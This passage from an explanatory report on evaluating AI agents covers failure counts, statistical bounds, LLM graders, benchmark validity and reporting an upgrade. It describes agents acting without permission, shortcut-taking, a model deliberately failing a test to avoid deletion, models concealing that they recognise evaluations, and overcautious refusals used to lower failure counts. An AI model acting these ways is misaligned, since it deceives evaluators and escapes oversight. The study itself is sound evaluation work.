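| Wrong fact or calculation | 25 | 17 | 0 | 42 |
| Acted without permission | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Unclear | 20 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 183 | 43 | 4 | 230 |

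Fixing instruction-reading errors would raise the score most, but all four severe failures come from the smallest category, which a developer who ranked the causes by count alone would fix last.

### What a clean record can rule out

If an evaluator sees no severe failure in 300 runs, the true rate may still be well above zero. With a severe failure rate of p, the chance of none in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

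p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

At 95% confidence, the evaluator can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. A handy approximation for n clean runs is 3/n:

| Independent runs without a severe failure | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The last row matches a strict industrial safety standard that Rabanser and colleagues cite, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. At $1 per run, that test would cost $300,000.

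If severe failures depend on the task, running 60 tasks five times each gives less information than 300 independent runs. In the worst case it gives only as much as 60 runs, and the upper limit on the severe failure rate rises to 5%. The same problem affects the Princeton finding that severe violations are rare on τ-bench. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, so even seeing no severe violations would be consistent with a rate as high as 2.3% if the runs were independent, or about 11% if the task fully determined the outcome.

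The limit also assumes that the grader notices every severe failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit after 300 runs with no recorded severe failures is about 1.2%. Ordinary test runs are therefore a poor way to find rare, severe failures. Evaluators can find more of them by creating situations in which they are likely, such as giving an agent permission to delete files it doesn't need to touch. They should report these results separately, because the failure rate in such situations is weak evidence of the rate in normal use.

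### Language models as graders of failures

People can't read thousands of long logs, so evaluators increasingly use language models to label them. Kapoor and colleagues had people check samples of the runs that GPT-5 had flagged:

| Benchmark | What the model looked for | Flags checked | Share that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broken instructions | 49 | 87% |
| τ-bench | Wrong details in the final action | 36 | 94% |
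| CORE-Bench | Checking its own work | 31 | 100% |

These results are good, but they cover only what the model flagged. The team did not measure how many cases the model missed, because that would have meant reading long logs in full. When 87 of 100 flagged failures are real, the true total is 87 if the model caught every failure and 174 if it caught half. To estimate the misses, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

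Agreement between models does not replace this check. Shen and colleagues had five language models grade the same 9,808 items from agents' runs as pass or fail. All five agreed on 86.3% of the items, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.573. The published figures imply that pairs of models agreed on about 94% of items on average, but would have agreed on about 85% by chance because one verdict was far more common than the other. Models can also share a bias and agree on a wrong answer, as Shen and colleagues point out.

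*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a language model's verdicts on cheating in programming tasks with human review and found the model highly effective in unambiguous cases. Ambiguous cases are harder for people too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without a judge. Evaluators could also use the logs of these runs to test a judge, by counting how many known cases of cheating it misses.

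How strict the judge should be depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues recommend minimising missed cases when looking for rare, serious events such as a deleted database, since people can quickly dismiss a few false alarms. For a table of common causes, false alarms matter as much as misses, because either can change which category looks largest.

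## Comparing evaluation suites and writing the full report

All the results in the running example come from one suite of 1,000 tasks, and another suite might give a different picture of the same upgrade. An evaluator who has to choose between two suites can run the same systems on both and compare:

1. how many of the abilities in the stated claim each suite tests;
2. how many pairs of systems it separates by more than run-to-run noise;
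3. how well its ranking matches results on work that neither suite contains;
4. whether outsiders can repeat the test, and at what price.

### A smooth ranking that predicts badly

Suppose that a company wants a system for office work. It runs six systems on an exam suite of multiple-choice questions and on an office suite of longer tasks. It then tries them on 500 of its own past jobs, which appear in neither suite:

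| System | Exam suite | Office suite | Held-back jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 42% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% | 30% |
| 3 | 68% | 55% | 47% |
| 4 | 72% | 45% | 35% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 39% |
| 6 | 80% | 61% | 52% |

The exam scores rise in even steps and vary little between runs. If their standard deviation from run to run is 0.5 points, two single-run scores have to be 1.96 × √2 × 0.5, or about 1.4 points, apart to differ significantly at the 5% level, and every pair is. The office scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the threshold is about 4.2 points, and two of the 15 pairs differ by less than that.

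| | Exam suite | Office suite |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities in the claim that the suite tests | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pairs of systems separated beyond run-to-run noise | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Pairs in the same order on the held-back jobs | 10 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Cost of one run of one system | $50 | $900 |

The exam suite ranks five pairs of systems in the wrong order, and four of those pairs differ by 7 to 12 points on the real jobs, more than the choice of 500 jobs would easily explain. The office suite misorders only systems 4 and 5, which it had not separated. If system 6 is too expensive, the company would choose system 5 using the exam suite and system 3 using the office suite. System 5 completes 39% of the company's jobs, and system 3 completes 47%.

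Running each system five times would cost $27,000 in total and let the office suite separate all 15 pairs. More runs cannot help the exam suite, because its errors don't come from noise. Six systems are still too few for a general verdict on either suite. Task-by-task predictions, such as those ADeLe makes from demand ratings, would give a stricter test than rankings. Better statistical methods can also help separate close pairs. In AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that statistical models that account for several sources of variation often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

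The tasks an evaluation suite should cover depend on the buyer. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, looking for realistic public-sector tasks that together make up whole processes, and for measures of cost and fairness. No benchmark met all the criteria. They also want the mix of tasks to match real work. Decisions may take up only a small part of an official's time, so a suite made up entirely of difficult decisions would miss the paperwork before and after them.

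### Keeping the held-back work unseen

Results on held-out items lose their value if anyone uses them to adjust the prompts or the scaffold. NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test.

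In the running example, a final test on 250 tasks would double the standard error of the four-point gain to 2.2 points, so the gain would no longer be statistically significant. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb. With 1,000 tasks, a developer would do better to write 50 extra tasks for tuning and use all 1,000 for the final test.

Publishing a suite lets outsiders repeat the test, but it also lets developers train on the tasks. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, advises evaluators to keep part of the data private and compare results on the public and private parts. If an evaluator splits 1,000 tasks at random and a system scores 80% on the public half and 70% on the private half, the gap is nearly four standard errors and strongly suggests that public tasks leaked into the training data. But developers can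 generate new training material from any tasks they see, so ISED concludes that only withholding a large share of the test substantially reduces the risk.

NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with large models that handle both images and text. Outsiders found faulty tasks in τ-bench, but they cannot do this when the tasks are secret. Auditors who agree to keep the tasks secret could check a sample, and the organisers could publish the tasks after retiring them.

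### How faults in tasks, runs and grading combine

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, models how faults at different stages of an agent evaluation add up. The tasks may not represent the intended ability, a simulated user may behave unlike a real one while the agent runs, and the grader may judge the result wrongly. Each stage gets a validity between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies them:

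V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulation) × V(grading).

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, the total is at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.42.

The multiplication assumes the losses are independent. Caban calls this optimistic when models from one company write the tasks, play the user and grade the answers, because they may share biases that estimates from other evaluations miss. The product can also be too pessimistic. Suppose validity means the share of tasks without a fault at a given stage. If the faults fall on different tasks, only 25% of tasks have no fault at any stage, but if they overlap as much as possible, 70% do. The product is therefore not a true upper limit, and Caban presents it as a conceptual bound rather than a theorem. An evaluator can avoid the assumption by checking the same 100 tasks at every stage and counting those with no fault.

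Caban did not calculate a total for any real benchmark. For τ-bench, the task validity is 0.62, because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people on the retail tasks, and the simulation validity from that experiment is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Multiplying the task and simulation figures would mean little, even if the grading validity were known, because they come from different sets of tasks.

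Caban measures grading validity by how well raters agree, so this measure is undefined when a single fixed rule does the grading. Such a rule is consistent but can still be wrong. For example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as a correct answer to "What is the capital of France?"

An easy safeguard is to run an agent that does nothing and see whether it scores above zero. Grynets and colleagues include this check in their method. They also compared the output of a database-migration system with a real database and found that only 108 of 216 converted units were correct, fewer than the system had reported as successful.

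### When a system recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a system suspects it is being tested. It might then be more careful than in ordinary use, or do worse on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

A system's written comments about a test are not a reliable measure of its awareness of being tested. IAPS reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes pre-deployment tests which indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems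 possible to monitor are weakening.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a system performs on it. A system may recognise a mathematics exam and still solve the problems as usual. In the running example, the greater risk is that the count of severe failures will be too low, since a system that recognises a test may avoid harmful actions it would otherwise take.

NAAIMES asks evaluators to report whenever a system expresses awareness of being tested, and warns that a system may be aware without saying so. A developer can also run 200 tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once worded like ordinary requests. At $1 a run, this costs $400. A difference in results would show that the signs affect the system's behaviour. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the system might have recognised both versions as tests.

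### What twelve benchmark papers disclosed

Outsiders can repeat an evaluation only if they know how it ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks with fixed questions. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on five fields and averaged the fields that applied:

| Field | Main requirements for full marks | Average, agent benchmarks | Average, older benchmarks |
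|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks and grader version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | Tools, stopping rule and an exact identifier for the software environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | Sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Token counts, running time, or dollars at a stated price | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | The three-part test described earlier | 0.31 | 0.62 |
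| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Of the eight agent papers, AgentBench had the highest overall score, 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA scored 0.20. None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models or gave an exact identifier for its software environment. Several gave a label, but its owner can later attach it to different software.

The comparison with older benchmarks is less certain. MBPP, one of the older benchmarks, got full marks for cost because it reported the computation used in training, while SWE-bench got zero despite reporting the same kind of information. Giving MBPP zero too would halve the older benchmarks' average for cost, to 0.25. The audit describes the papers that introduced these benchmarks, some of them years old, and later work such as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes costs.

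Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They recommend having the evaluation software write a file with the missing details after every run, and they provide the code to do this for two existing agents, in additions of about 30 lines. After the initial set-up, this adds almost no work per result. A leaderboard could require the file with every submission without waiting for developers to agree on a standard.

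### What official guidance asks for

NIST released draft voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers statistical analysis, data sharing, and how to keep claims within the evidence. NIST encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

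Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the team behind the reliability study, asks evaluators to report how each task's result varies between runs, how severe the failures are and what the worst outcomes were. It also asks that claims specify whether a person will check the system's work, because an accuracy of 90% may be enough for an assistant but too low for a system that acts alone.

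ISED recommends that every evaluator state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. In its example, 83 correct answers out of 100 give a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so another system that scores 87 may not be better.

A report on an upgrade should also give the interval for the change itself. In the running example, the old version's interval (67.2% to 72.8%) overlaps the new version's (71.3% to 76.7%), but the paired comparison shows that the gain is very unlikely to be chance.

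### The upgrade on one page

The developer in the running example can now put its results on one page. These results come from earlier sections, except for the scores by kind of task, the human baseline, the costs and the last four rows of the longer table, which are new assumptions.

The claim at the top reads: "The new version solves 74% of these 1,000 tasks in the configuration below, up from 70%."

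| Kind of task (200 each) | Yardstick | Old version | New version | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Program runs at least twice as fast | 72.5% | 85.0% | 6 | 31 |
| Mathematics | Proof passes an automatic checker | 65.0% | 73.0% | 8 | 24 |
| Writing | 50 office professionals: 78% | 75.0% | 82.5% | 7 | 22 |
| Research | 50 office professionals: 81% | 70.0% | 66.5% | 9 | 2 |
| Spreadsheets | 50 office professionals: 88% | 67.5% | 63.0% | 10 | 1 |
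| All tasks | | 70.0% | 74.0% | 40 | 80 |

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall change | Up 4.0 points, 95% interval 1.9 to 6.1 |
| Settings | Same scaffold, effort level and limit of 2 million tokens per task; exact versions and dates in the linked file |
| Cost per task | $0.80 for the old version, $1.00 for the new one |
| Regressions | Spreadsheets; research suspected, with a retest planned |
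| Five runs of each task, new version | 646 solved every time, 134 sometimes, 220 never |
| Failures in the main run, new version | 260, of which 30 came from faulty tasks or crashed machines |
| Causes of the other 230 | Misread instructions 84, poor planning or giving up 71, wrong fact or calculation 42, acting without permission 9, unclear 24 |
| Harm from the other 230 | None 183, recoverable loss 43, severe 4 |
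| Shortcuts | 5 in a random 100 successes from each version |
| Signs of evaluation awareness | The system mentioned a possible test in 3% of runs |
| Not tested | Learning from feedback, images, languages other than English, projects longer than a day |
| Conflict of interest | The developer ran and graded the tests |

A software company reading this page can expect a gain of 12.5 points on work like the coding tasks, while an accounting firm can see good reason to keep the old version. A reader who knew only that the score was "up four points" would probably switch all work to the new version. A company whose work resembles the whole suite can use both. If it sent only spreadsheet tasks to the old version, it would solve 749 of 1,000 tasks for $960, compared with 740 for $1,000 with the new version alone. If the retest confirms the decline in research, sending that work to the old version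 too would raise the total to 756 and lower the cost to $920.

For every 100 tasks, the new version solves four more than the old one and costs $20 more, which is $5 per additional success. Neither version is better on both cost and accuracy, so the choice depends on how much a solved task is worth.

The four severe failures matter most to a company that plans to let the system work unattended. At the same rate, 10,000 jobs would produce about 40 severe failures, with a plausible range of about 11 to 102. Since all four came from acting without permission, the company could remove the system's ability to delete files or make payments before putting it to use.

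The number of shortcuts is the least certain result. Finding five in 100 for each version suggests a true gain of about 3.8 points, but with samples this small, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 9 points. Reading the logs of all 1,440 successes would largely settle the question. That would take 120 hours at five minutes per log, though a language model could do a first pass if people checked a sample of the logs it flagged and of those it didn't.

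### Getting the page read and keeping it honest

Few buyers will read hundreds of pages, so most will miss a regression on page 195 of a system card. A single page solves this only if the developer cannot choose which results go on it. NAAIMES describes preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve the plan and a draft report before they start testing. The developer could publish the page in advance with its results left blank. Anyone could then see if the spreadsheet row was later removed. The developer would lose some flexibility because it would have to explain any later change.

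Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold bad results. Buyers can ask for the page before signing a contract, or pay for their own test. Running both versions once on all 1,000 tasks would cost $1,800 at the prices above. But an outside tester needs access to the old version, so the developer should keep it available for some time after release.

Some secrecy is justified. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the system's developer. Only the trusted bodies and the developer should receive instructions for getting past a safeguard, but that doesn't justify withholding the number of lost spreadsheet tasks from the public.

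Once a measure affects sales, developers have a reason to improve the score rather than the system. The developer in the example could train the next version on the 10 lost spreadsheet tasks, which would raise the score without restoring the wider skill. New tasks of the same kind would show whether that skill had returned. The developer could also reduce severe failures by making the system refuse more work, which a separate count of refusals would reveal. If each new task takes two hours to write and check, replacing all 200 spreadsheet tasks would take 400 hours. Replacing 50 per release would take 100 hours and leave 150 for comparison with earlier versions.
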